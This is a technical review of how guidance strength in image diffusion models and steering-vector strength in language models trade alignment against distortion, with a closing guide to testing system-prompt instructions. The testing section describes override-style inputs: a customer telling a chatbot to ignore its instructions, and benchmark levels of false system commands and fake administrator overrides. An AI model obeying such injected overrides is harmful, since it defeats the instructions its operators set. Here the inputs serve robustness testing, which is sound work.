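Even within one generator, the best guidance strength depends on the prompt. In *Prompt-Aware Classifier Free Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Zhang and Li (2025) give two examples for Stable Diffusion XL, which they ran with a default of 5. "A white car" came out best at 3, and a prompt listing different fruits in a silver bowl came out best at 8.

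### The price of a closer match

Metzer, Elad and colleagues put the choice of w on a mathematical footing in *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, published in November 2026. They compare guided pictures with those the same model produces at w = 1. Let q be the distribution of the guided pictures and p₁ the distribution at w = 1. Two quantities describe what guidance does:

- The alignment gain A is the increase in the average of log p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that picture x belongs to prompt c. The model's own two scores supply this probability.
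- The perception cost C is KL(q‖p₁), the distance of the guided pictures from the model's ordinary pictures for that prompt.

Both use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a gain of one nat multiplies a typical picture's p(c | x) by about 2.7.

Exact tilting gives the largest possible gain for any cost, as Lu also proved. The new result is the price of a little more gain. Define F(w) as the logarithm of the average of p(c | x)ʷ⁻¹ over the pictures at w = 1. For exact tilting,

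A = F′(w) − F′(1)

C = (w − 1) F′(w) − F(w)

If w rises slightly, A grows by F″(w) times the change, and C grows by (w − 1) F″(w) times the change. Dividing the second by the first gives

dC/dA = w − 1

At a guidance strength of w = 1, a small increase in alignment adds almost no divergence. At w = 6.25, a recommended setting for one FLUX.2 generator, divergence grows at a rate of 5.25 nats for each nat of alignment gained. This rate always rises with w.

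The invented swan stories follow the same rule, because the calculation there tilted the distribution exactly. This table counts only the color of the swan:

| w | Stories with a black swan | Alignment gain | Perception cost | Price of the next nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.90 nats | 0.97 nats | 1 |
| 3 | 99% | 2.46 nats | 1.70 nats | 2 |

Raising the guidance strength w from 1 to 2 loses about half a nat for each nat gained. Raising it from 2 to 3 loses 1.3 nats for each nat gained, and there is much less left to gain.

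### Measuring gain and cost with the model's own predictions

Let I_w be the squared difference between the clean estimates with and without the prompt, added up over the whole run at scale w, with each step weighted by how much it increases 1/σ². Then

C = ½ (w − 1)² I_w

A = ½ (2w − 1) I_w − ½ I₁

Guidance already needs both estimates, so a developer can measure the gain and C during ordinary generation without extra computation. These formulas apply only to samplers that add fresh noise during generation. They also cover the whole path from noise to picture, so C can be higher than it would be for the finished pictures alone.

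Real guidance moves a model further from its learned distribution than exact tilting would for the same gain. For zebra images from DiT-XL/2, an older generator, Metzer and colleagues calculated that guidance at w = 3 moved the output by at least 10.1 nats, while exact tilting would have reached the same gain with 3.9. At w = 5, guidance moved it by at least 43 nats, compared with 11 for exact tilting.

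Two checks support the measurements. The model's own p(c | x), used as a classifier, sorted real photographs into ten categories with up to 91% accuracy. In all 100 categories tested, the distance between guided and unguided pictures, measured with a separate vision network, grew with every increase in w, as the perception cost did.

For an unlikely picture, though, a high perception cost may not be bad. The cost measures distance from the pictures the model draws at w = 1. If those pictures show an ordinary shrimp, the user wants to move away from them, and the formula counts the improvement as a loss. The alignment gain has a similar weakness. If the model links "a shrimp made of steel" mainly with shrimp, the gain may rise when the picture merely looks more like a shrimp.

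### Subjects and generators respond differently

A single guidance strength will be too weak for some subjects and too strong for others, because subjects differ in how much alignment they gain and how much they lose in exchange. In DiT-XL/2, goldfish gained a lot of alignment with little loss. Coral reefs gained little even when the loss was large, and most of that gain came from adding more coral. With ordinary guidance at w = 7, pictures in the category "hook" turned almost completely white.

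A larger model does not always respond better to guidance. For "a photo of a zebra", the FLUX.2 generator with 4 billion parameters gained more alignment at the same cost than the one with 9 billion. The smaller model drew zebras in natural surroundings, while the larger one placed them against a plain white background. Metzer and colleagues suspect that the natural setting accounts for the higher gain, because people usually photograph zebras in such settings.

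They also measure variety with a coverage index,

N = exp(−KL(q‖p))

Here p is the distribution of pictures the model draws with an empty prompt. If a prompt selects some of these pictures without changing their relative probabilities, N is the share it selects, and −log N is the prompt's surprisal. Guidance then reduces this coverage further, raising −log N by the alignment gain plus the perception cost. In the swan table, moving from w = 1 to w = 2 adds 1.90 + 0.97 = 2.87 nats, so about 6% of the coverage at w = 1 remains.

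The starting value can indicate how specific a prompt is for a particular model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, −log N was 4.0 nats for an animal, 6.0 for a dog and 11.3 for a golden retriever. Metzer and colleagues compared −log N for 41 such prompts with each prompt's share of matching pictures in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. For each additional nat of rarity in COCO, −log N rose by about 0.91 nats. Prompts with similar shares could still have values several nats apart, so −log N works best for comparing more and less detailed versions of one prompt.

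Some subjects also lose variety at a lower w than others. In the smaller FLUX.2 generator at w = 6.25, every picture of a corgi in space showed the dog in the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still had different buildings and framing at w = 13. A user who wants several distinct versions of an unusual scene may therefore need a lower w than one who wants a single good picture.

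### Do unlikely pictures need stronger guidance?

Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give a reason to answer yes. They assume that a model's pictures for a prompt are a mixture. A share π truly fits the prompt, and the rest ignores it. Removing the second group leads to a guidance scale that changes during the run:

w = r / (r − (1 − π))

The ratio r compares how well the unfinished picture fits the prompt with how well a random picture would. With π = 0.85, the value used for text prompts, a picture with r = 10 gets a guidance scale of w = 1.02, which adds almost no extra push. At r = 0.3, w is 2, and at r = 0.2 it is 4. The software caps w so that it can't grow without limit.

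They applied this to 60 prompts at four levels of difficulty, from requests for pictures the model had probably memorized, such as Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, to very hard ones. The average scale rose with difficulty. Two runs of the same prompt could also receive very different amounts of guidance, because one happened to start closer to a good picture. The study did not measure whether the method improved the pictures for harder prompts. Its quality tests used ImageNet categories, which are mostly ordinary subjects.

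Metzer and colleagues asked how much alignment a given cost buys. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "a dog in space" was easier to strengthen than "a dog", and other unusual prompts showed the same pattern. They suggest that an unusual scene leaves more room for improvement. They then started with a zebra and added details such as goggles and a sled, one at a time, in three generators:

- In the smaller FLUX.2 generator, more detailed prompts generally gained more at the same cost, although adding "pulling a wooden sled" lowered the gain. The zebra often ended up on the sled.
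- In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gain mostly fell with each detail after the goggles, and the pictures left out several of the requested details.
- In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt with goggles gained the most, and the longer prompts were close together.

These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different quantities. Feedback Guidance estimates how much correction a picture needs, while the alignment gain measures how much a correction achieves relative to the distortion it adds. A picture of a dog in space could need more guidance and respond well to it, whereas a picture of a zebra pulling a sled could need more but hardly respond, so raising w would mainly add distortion. Because results are inconsistent across generators, nobody can yet choose w from a prompt's rarity alone.

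Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MAMBO-G*, found a reason to reduce guidance when the push from the prompt is large relative to the model's prediction without the prompt. At the first step there is only noise, so the push is the same whatever the noise is and cannot be adapted to the picture. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, runs with a high ratio of push size to prediction size at this step produced clearly worse pictures than other runs of the same prompts. The best guidance strength, w, fell roughly exponentially as the ratio rose.

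Their method lowers w when the ratio is high, which happens mostly at the start. On Qwen-Image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it raised the average ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, from 0.20 to 1.02. At 256 by 256 pixels, the score rose less, from 0.53 to 0.83. An unusual prompt might well produce a large early push and so receive less guidance at first. This would fit with Feedback Guidance, which applies most of its guidance later, once the picture has begun to take shape.

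### Changing when and how guidance acts

Limited-interval guidance keeps w high only at middle noise levels. This limits the early loss of variety, and late guidance does little good anyway because the predictions with and without the prompt have almost converged. Koulischer and colleagues compared it with constant guidance and their own method on ImageNet, after tuning each one. Lower FID scores are better:

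| Method | Sampler that adds fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guidance | 5.00 | 2.97 |
| Limited-interval guidance | 3.59 | 2.31 |
| Feedback Guidance | 3.76 | 2.50 |

The simple rule did slightly better by this measure than the adaptive one. The simple rule's best interval depends on the generator, the sampler and the quality measure, so a developer has to search for it. The test provides little evidence about steel shrimps, because a rare attribute might need guidance at a different time from a common subject.

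Adaptive projected guidance (APG) changes the direction of the push by weakening the part that only stretches the clean estimate, since that stretching is one cause of oversaturated color. In tests by Metzer and colleagues with three subjects in FLUX.2, APG gained about 20% to 30% more alignment than ordinary guidance at the same cost. Across six categories in DiT-XL/2, the difference ranged from 15% less to 19% more. APG can also work together with an interval, which changes the timing of the push.

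Choosing a guidance scale for each prompt has improved measured results only slightly so far. Zhang and Li trained a small network to predict picture quality at several scales from the prompt alone, then used the scale with the best prediction. On 3,000 ordinary captions, FID improved from 31.04 with a fixed scale to 30.74, and a score for how well the picture matched the caption rose from 0.31 to 0.33. Without guidance, FID was 62.44, so using guidance mattered far more than adjusting its scale for each prompt. The benefit could be larger for unusual prompts, which probably vary more in the scale they need, but the experiment did not test this because it used ordinary captions.

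### Changing the prompt instead

When a picture generated at the default guidance scale lacks the unusual attribute, the best-tested remedies change the prompt. An earlier method called R2F alternates between the rare prompt and a more common one with the same attribute. For "a hairy frog", it might use "a hairy animal" for part of the run to establish the hair, while the original prompt supplies the frog.

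Lee and colleagues blend the two prompts at every step instead of alternating. If s_rare and s_common are the scores with each prompt, the generator uses

(1 − γ) s_rare + γ s_common

in place of the usual conditional score. A formula recalculates γ at each step, and it averaged about 0.5. Fixed values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked better than extreme ones, but none matched the recalculated value.

The formula sets γ to bring the guided score as close as possible to s_rare. But ordinary sampling at w = 1 uses exactly s_rare, without blending, and the researchers' examples at w = 1 were poor, so closeness to that score cannot be the whole reason the method works. Blending may help partly by reducing an excessive push. Even an arbitrary second prompt raised the average score for single objects from 63 to 71, compared with 88 for a prompt that GPT-4o chose to fit.

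Jiang and colleagues do nearly the opposite and push away from the common version. They add an extra term to ordinary guidance:

k × (score for "a shrimp made of steel" − score for "a shrimp")

By Bayes' rule, this difference points toward pictures in which a shrimp is more recognizably made of steel. It exaggerates the steel without exaggerating the shrimp. The best average result came at k = 5. At k = 9 an octopus lost its clear outline, much as a picture does when w is too high. The method also gives the generator an outline taken from an ordinary picture of the object to protect the shape.

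One of the paper's comparisons shows the effect of raising w alone. It replaces "a shrimp" in the extra term with an empty prompt, which turns the formula into ordinary guidance with w raised by k. This version also beat the unmodified generator, but subtracting the common subject worked better overall. So for rare attributes, pushing toward the attribute works better than pushing harder toward the whole prompt.

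Both groups used RareBench, a set of 320 prompts for rare subjects, and had a language model score the match between picture and prompt from 0 to 100. Averaging its eight categories gives these results:

| Generator and method | Test by Lee and colleagues | Test by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with R2F | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with blending | 84.1 | Not tested |
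| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Not tested | 79.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the extra term and outline | Not tested | 88.4 |

R2F improved the same generator by 14 points in one test and by less than 2 in the other. Almost all of the difference comes from the unmodified generator's score, so the size of any reported improvement depends heavily on how the researchers ran and graded the baseline. Neither group tested the other's method, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is better. Jiang and colleagues also had people rate the pictures, and their method averaged 91, against 78 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5.

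Blending needs a third prediction at each step, which increased the time per picture from 27 to 38 seconds. That may still be faster than generating several pictures at different values of w and choosing among them.

Scenes with several unrelated objects are harder. In *Replace in Translation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) start with a common scene and change it step by step. For a cat astronaut riding a horse on the moon, the generator first draws a man riding a horse on grassland, then replaces the grassland with the moon, and then the man with the cat astronaut. After each replacement, the software checks that the requested objects are present and returns to the previous picture if any are missing. With two objects, 91% of the requested objects appeared in the pictures, but only 45% did with five.

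## Adding a steering vector inside a language model

A developer with access to a language model's activations can steer the model by adding a vector to them. The developer first multiplies the vector by a number called the strength, which works much like the guidance scale of an image generator. Researchers can raise the strength while keeping the model, the question and the vector's direction fixed. They can't adjust the force of a prompt this precisely, so experiments with steering vectors give the clearest evidence of what happens when steering goes too far.

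### Building and adding the vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy and medicine:

1. They had a language model write 500 texts that expressed the concept. For comparison, they used 500 texts that expressed the opposite, or 500 that the model they wanted to steer had written from an empty prompt.
2. They ran each text through that model, recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the text's tokens.
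3. They subtracted the comparison texts' average from the concept texts' average to get the steering vector v.
4. When the model processed a new prompt, they replaced the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the concept average is (3, 1) and the comparison average is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). Adding v at strength 1 moves a token's activations from (2, 2) to (4, 1), which is close to the concept average. Adding it at strength 5 moves them to (12, −3), far from the activations of both sets of texts.

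### What happens as the strength rises

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured the breakdown in Qwen3.5-27B. The model answered the same 313 prompts at each steering strength, and GPT-4o-mini scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 passing.

| Strength | Average coherence | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 313 |
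| 3 | 26 | 63 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

A clear refusal counts as coherent, so the low scores mean the text itself had broken down. One answer at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row, and one at strength 5 was almost empty.

Cao and colleagues made these vectors by subtracting the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy, rather than by contrasting prompts, and added them at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. When they used a different fine-tuned copy and only four layers, all 313 answers passed at strength 3. A strength that is safe for one vector and set of layers may therefore be far too high for another.

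Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviors, such as extraversion, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. Coherence averaged 49.3 for steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B and about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance to the question averaged 44 with steering and around 80 with prompting. The steering averages cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so a well-chosen strength probably lowers coherence and relevance by less. As the strength rose, coherence kept falling, while the target trait became more pronounced and then faded.

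Coherence also depends on whether steering amplifies or suppresses a trait. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered six traits, including humor and sycophancy, in both directions in two instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For every trait in both models, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply under amplification than under suppression. They argue that this happens because amplifying a trait pushes the model toward answers it would rarely give, while suppressing it leads to more neutral ones.

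Their measurements only partly support this explanation. They computed the perplexity of the steered answers under the unsteered model, which shows how improbable those answers normally are. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose more when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, as the explanation predicts. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose about equally in both directions, although coherence did not fall equally.

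### The activation-manifold account

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the idea that ordinary inputs produce activations in or near a small region of the space of possible activations, called a manifold. The model's later layers learned to process activations from that region. A small push can change a trait without going far from the manifold. A large push leaves it, and the later layers process the result less reliably. Xu and colleagues call this validity decay and describe it with the formula

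D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]⁻ᵖ

Here m is the steering strength, m₀ is the strength at which the steered activations meet the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. The account predicts preference and utility. Preference is the log odds of an answer that has the trait over a matching answer that lacks it. Utility is the log odds that the model gives either answer instead of something else.

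preference = (a m + b) D(m) + c

utility = d D(m) + e

The other letters are constants that Xu and colleagues fitted to the data. This invented example uses m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and a = 1, with b and c at zero:

| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Strengths 1 and 4 give the same preference, but validity is four times as high at strength 1. This matches the pattern Bas and Novak found, in which a trait grows and then fades as strength increases, while coherence only falls. For small pushes, validity barely changes, and the formula reduces to the additive rule Bigelow and colleagues proposed for moderate strengths.

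The fitted curves usually explained more than 95% of the variation in tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, including separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths. The formula could also fit either a decline in preference or a leveling off, which occurs when p = ½. The method uses the curves to infer the distance from the manifold instead of measuring it. Its measure of utility also counts a sensible answer in different words as a failure.

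Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled up the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. If their account is right, pushing activations too far causes the breakdown regardless of the method used.

### How strength changes the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed the effect on individual tokens, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Each token z has a score M(z), which is its average log probability after the concept texts minus its average after the comparison texts. The definitions imply that steering changes the token's probability like this, before rescaling so that the total is 1:

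new weight of z = p(z) × e^(α M(z))

This is tilting, with the strength as the power. In an invented example, a developer steers a model toward joy while it completes "I feel ___":

| Strength | "fine" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

"Happy" suits the goal, but it becomes less likely once steering is strong enough for "ecstatic" to dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as steering gets stronger, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the tokens with the highest or lowest scores. Tokens that belong to the concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens. Some range of strengths should therefore be useful, where the concept is already likely but a few extreme words have not yet crowded out the rest.

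They also proved that, at small strengths, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the added error. At very large strengths, the error levels off. Real models rescale their activations before choosing a token, so a very strong vector outweighs everything else in them and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

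Tests on eleven models confirmed most of these patterns. The share of answers that expressed a concept usually rose along an S-shaped curve, as predicted. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens for the joy vectors included "happiness" and "laughter". But sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated, which may be one reason traits faded at high strengths in Bas and Novak's tests.

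The theory is less successful at predicting which tokens become most likely. The scores identified these tokens at the final layer but generally not at the middle layers, where people usually steer. Because the theory covers only one token at a time, it also can't predict the steering strength at which a whole answer stops making sense.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered states almost surely match no prompt. A model accepts prompts up to a limited length, so there are finitely many prompts, and they produce finitely many points in a continuous space of activations. Shifting one point by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random vectors and vectors made by subtracting averages. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

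The researchers tested this on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations it produced. The algorithm recovered the prompt when the model was unsteered, but failed at the first token whenever the model was steered. When the researchers had it choose the closest available tokens instead, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced an ordinary, unsteered answer.

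The proof does not explain why text breaks down. It applies equally to strengths of 0.01 and 5, yet all of Qwen3.5-27B's answers were coherent at strength 1. So a state that no prompt can produce does not necessarily make the text incoherent. The manifold account depends on how far the state is from ordinary ones, which the proof does not address. The main lesson for developers is that testing a model with prompts does not cover the states that a steering vector creates.

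### Is steering worth the loss of fluency?

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared three steering methods with prompting and light fine-tuning. They tried to make four models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots, in response to requests like "Tell a story". They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model.

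In the base models, steering that introduced the concept also made the text much less fluent. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent but hardly mentioned the concept more than they did without steering. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts more successfully and with better fluency. Steering did better at removing toxic language.

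Izawa and colleagues considerably changed the behavior of two instruction-tuned models, so such models do not always resist steering. The source of the vectors may matter. Macocco and colleagues made theirs from sentences another model had written about each concept, while Izawa and colleagues used answers to the same questions under contrasting system instructions. Neither study compared the two approaches.

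The study also shows that perplexity, a common check on steered text, is unreliable. Its correlation with fluency was 0 across 48 combinations of model and method, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The carrot sentence contains 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6, and repeating it once lowers the ratio to 0.3. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio works best for comparing texts of similar length.

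Multiple-choice knowledge tests, which only require a model to pick a letter rather than write a passage, can also miss the damage. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on one such test, MMLU, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at steering strengths that made written answers incoherent.

### One vector on many inputs

A vector can work on average and still fail on particular requests. Bas and Novak summarize a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that many behaviors did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

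Even a perfectly consistent vector would have uneven effects. Under Bigelow and colleagues' rule, a vector adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a behavior. Adding 3 (in natural logarithms) would raise a 50% chance to 95%, but a 0.1% chance to only 2%. A strength that is enough for one request may therefore be far too weak for another where the behavior is initially less likely. This cannot explain why some vectors have the opposite of their intended effect.

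How well steering works also depends on the kind of behavior. Bas and Novak report that Llama 3.1 8B expressed personality traits about as well with steering (91 out of 100) as with a prompt (88), but for public figures it scored 51 with steering and 89 with a prompt. They conclude that a vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply facts about a person. The model did well when prompted, so it evidently had the facts, and the vector must have failed to bring them into the answer.

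The paper's ranking of behaviors is uncertain, however. It states that personality traits reached lower peaks than personas such as pirates, which is hard to reconcile with average scores of 91 for traits and 67 for personas. The separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked (correlation −0.05), so developers have to test each vector on real output.

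### Models that correct themselves

Sometimes a model returns to the user's question while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward unrelated topics while the models answered "explain how" questions. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

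Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Instructing the 70B model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. These figures count only restarts that the model stated explicitly, so they miss any cases where it returned to the question without saying so.

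Self-correction was most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering led to repetition. The model probably doesn't need to detect the vector to correct itself, because off-topic text alone seems to be enough to prompt a correction. When given an off-topic opening, the model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time without steering and 2% to 3% with it, so the vector made correction less likely.

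The steered model stayed on topic better after correcting itself than after McKenzie and colleagues supplied on-topic text of the same length, so something besides the on-topic text may help it stay there. Self-correction is, in effect, reversion to the prior partway through an answer. It limits the harm from an unwanted vector, but could also undo steering that a developer wants.

### Pushing fewer parts or fewer tokens

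Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering a much smaller part of the model. Attention works through many components called heads. In each of their two main models, three heads in a single layer contributed strongly to all six traits, so the researchers added the vector only to those heads. They measured the average trait score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen2.5 7B, the score was 18 with the usual method and 61 when steering only the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which may make them harder to use.

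Another option is to train the vector instead of subtracting averages. Xu and colleagues' SPLIT method strengthens the preference for a trait while keeping both matching answers likely. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines trait, instruction following and fluency, Gemma 2 9B scored 1.06 with subtracted averages, 1.56 with an existing training method and 1.65 with SPLIT, so most of the gain comes from training the vector at all.

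In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) adapted the push to each token. They measured where a token's activations lay along the steering direction and left the token alone if it was already on the desired side of a boundary. One version moved all other tokens to a fixed target. The other reflected them across the boundary, so tokens farther from it were pushed more. With the boundary at 0, a token at −2 would move to 2, and one at −0.1 would move only to 0.1.

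Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B received system instructions to deceive or dismiss the user and were then steered back toward honesty or compassion. At the best settings, fixed and adaptive steering strengths restored these traits about equally well in single answers. In longer conversations, the models repeated themselves less with adaptive strengths. When the goal was compassion, coherence declined over ten turns with a fixed strength but held steady with adaptive ones.

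The adaptive versions also mostly did better on tests of general ability. The exception was the fixed-target version when it steered Llama toward honesty, because much ordinary text fell near or below the boundary and received a push it didn't need. On MASK, a separate honesty test, the fixed-target version raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the reflecting version raised it to 75.5%.

These experiments steered models back toward behavior that their training already favors. Coherence collapses sooner when researchers amplify an unusual trait, so adaptive steering might work less well for that purpose. Herbster and colleagues did not test this.

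Angular steering rotates the activations toward a trait instead of adding a vector, so it changes their direction but not their length. According to Izawa and colleagues, earlier work found that rotation limited the damage to perplexity. This is weak evidence that the text was better, because perplexity tracked fluency poorly in the carrot study.

### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the steering strength in two steps. The developer first finds the highest strength at which the model has not clearly degenerated. The signs of degeneration are a few tokens holding nearly all the probability, or output that no longer depends on the prompt. From the strengths up to that maximum, the developer then picks the one that expresses the concept most while keeping quality above a set limit.

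Herbster and colleagues used a similar rule with a numerical limit. They chose the layer, strength and token positions that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of the model's coherence with good instructions and no steering. If that baseline were 90, they would rule out any setting with an average coherence below 81.

The tested strengths should be close together, since coherence in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 94 to 26 between strengths 1 and 3. Each vector also needs its own test, because when McKenzie and colleagues applied one strength to many vectors, some had too little effect and others produced gibberish. The test should use a wide range of real requests, because the best strength varies with the prompt. It should also compare steering with plain prompting, which may work better.

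An average can also hide complete failures. A coherence score of 81 could mean that every answer is slightly less coherent, or that nine answers in ten score 90 and the tenth scores 0. The developer should therefore count the incoherent answers as well as average the scores.

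## Testing in advance whether an instruction will hold

A written instruction needs testing before release as much as a steering vector does, because a developer cannot tell from the wording whether a model will follow it. The failures described so far suggest four tests, all of which can use Farajidizaji and Raina's design. They changed only the opening instruction line and kept the rest of the prompt identical, so any systematic difference in the answers came from that line. A developer should also try several wordings, because a model may follow one and not another.

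### Four steps for one instruction

Suppose a company's router loses its settings whenever it restarts. The company adds a line to its support chatbot's system instruction that forbids it from telling customers to restart the router.

1. Measure how likely the forbidden advice is without the line. If the chatbot recommends a restart in answer to 170 of 200 real questions, the line has to overcome an 85% prior. Rana's forbidden-word curve suggests that bans fail most often when the prior is this strong. For an instruction that demands something, the developer counts how often it already appears.
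2. Raise the difficulty in steps. The first questions are ones that rarely led to the advice, and the next are ones that nearly always did. Then a customer asks whether a restart would help, and finally one tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and explain how to restart.
3. Test near the edge of the scope. A customer whose laptop has frozen should still hear that restarting it may help.
4. Show a judge the answers with and without the line side by side, and ask which one solves the customer's problem better. A judge that sees one answer at a time can miss what the instruction has removed.

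Counting works poorly in the first step if the demanded output never appears, because zero cases in 200 could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. A developer with access to token probabilities can instead write a good answer by hand and divide its perplexity with the instruction by its perplexity without it. If the instruction lowers the perplexity from 12 to 6, the ratio is 0.5, and the instruction has supplied one bit of evidence per token. A ratio near 1 means the instruction barely helps. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a similar ratio, called instruction-following difficulty, to choose training examples, so using it to predict whether one line in a prompt will hold is an extrapolation.

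The fourth step depends on a reliable judge. Macocco and colleagues graded about 1,200 texts themselves and compared their grades with a language model's, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.78 on whether a text contained the requested concept, 0.62 on fluency and 0.46 on whether it followed the instruction. The model often gave full marks where people saw only a weak link to the request. A developer should therefore grade a sample by hand before trusting an automatic judge.

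### Finding the level at which a model gives way

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned the second step into a systematic test. It alters 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, with five levels of each. Six of these, including typing errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, leave the right answer unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should say so.

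A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them. For most kinds of disturbance, Golsefid assigned the level by measuring how much the text had changed, instead of using the level requested from the generator. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of the originals, so its threshold is 71%.

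Conflicting instructions rise from a mild suggestion (level 1) to a hint at the wrong operation (2), an explicit order to disregard the task (3), a false system command (4) and a false administrator's override (5). The results for the disturbances that caused a collapse in at least one model were:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original problems | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
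| Collapse point, conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Collapse point, irrelevant sentences | None | None | 1 | None |
| Collapse point, unneeded extra detail | None | None | 3 | None |
| Collapse point, typing errors | None | None | None | 2 |
| Collapse point, unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Conflicting instructions caused all four models to collapse, but rewording and reformatting never did. A developer who tested only paraphrases would therefore have wrongly concluded that all four were robust. GPT-4o-mini collapsed after only a hint, while o4-mini and Gemini collapsed only under the strongest attack.

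The exact levels are less certain than the pattern. There were 600 problems with conflicting instructions, or about 120 per level if evenly spread, so chance could move an accuracy near the threshold by several points. A relative threshold is also easier for weak models to meet. Phi-4-mini can fall to 58% accuracy before it counts as collapsing. That would be unacceptable in most products, so a developer should also set an absolute minimum. The conflicting text was part of the problem, and a separate system instruction might hold better or worse against it.

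How often the models detected an unanswerable problem depended on why it was unanswerable. They detected 92% to 95% of the problems with missing information. Of the problems with an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini detected 47% and the other three models only 7% to 8%. When they missed the impossible premise, they did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt's request for a final number may have encouraged this, but the same request did not stop them from detecting missing information.

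### Perplexity as a guide to wording

This testing takes time, so a quick calculation that predicts the result would be useful. Perplexity is the obvious candidate, and some early evidence favors it. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) studied why similar prompts give such different results. The 175-billion-parameter model OPT sorted news articles correctly 41% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% when asked for "the most accurate label".

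"Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation" tested about 100 or more versions of the prompt for each task and measured the perplexity of each one together with its input. Prompts with lower perplexity usually worked better, but not on every task. For OPT, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for sorting news and −0.51 for sorting encyclopedia entries, but slightly positive for film reviews (0.14) and offensive tweets (0.18).

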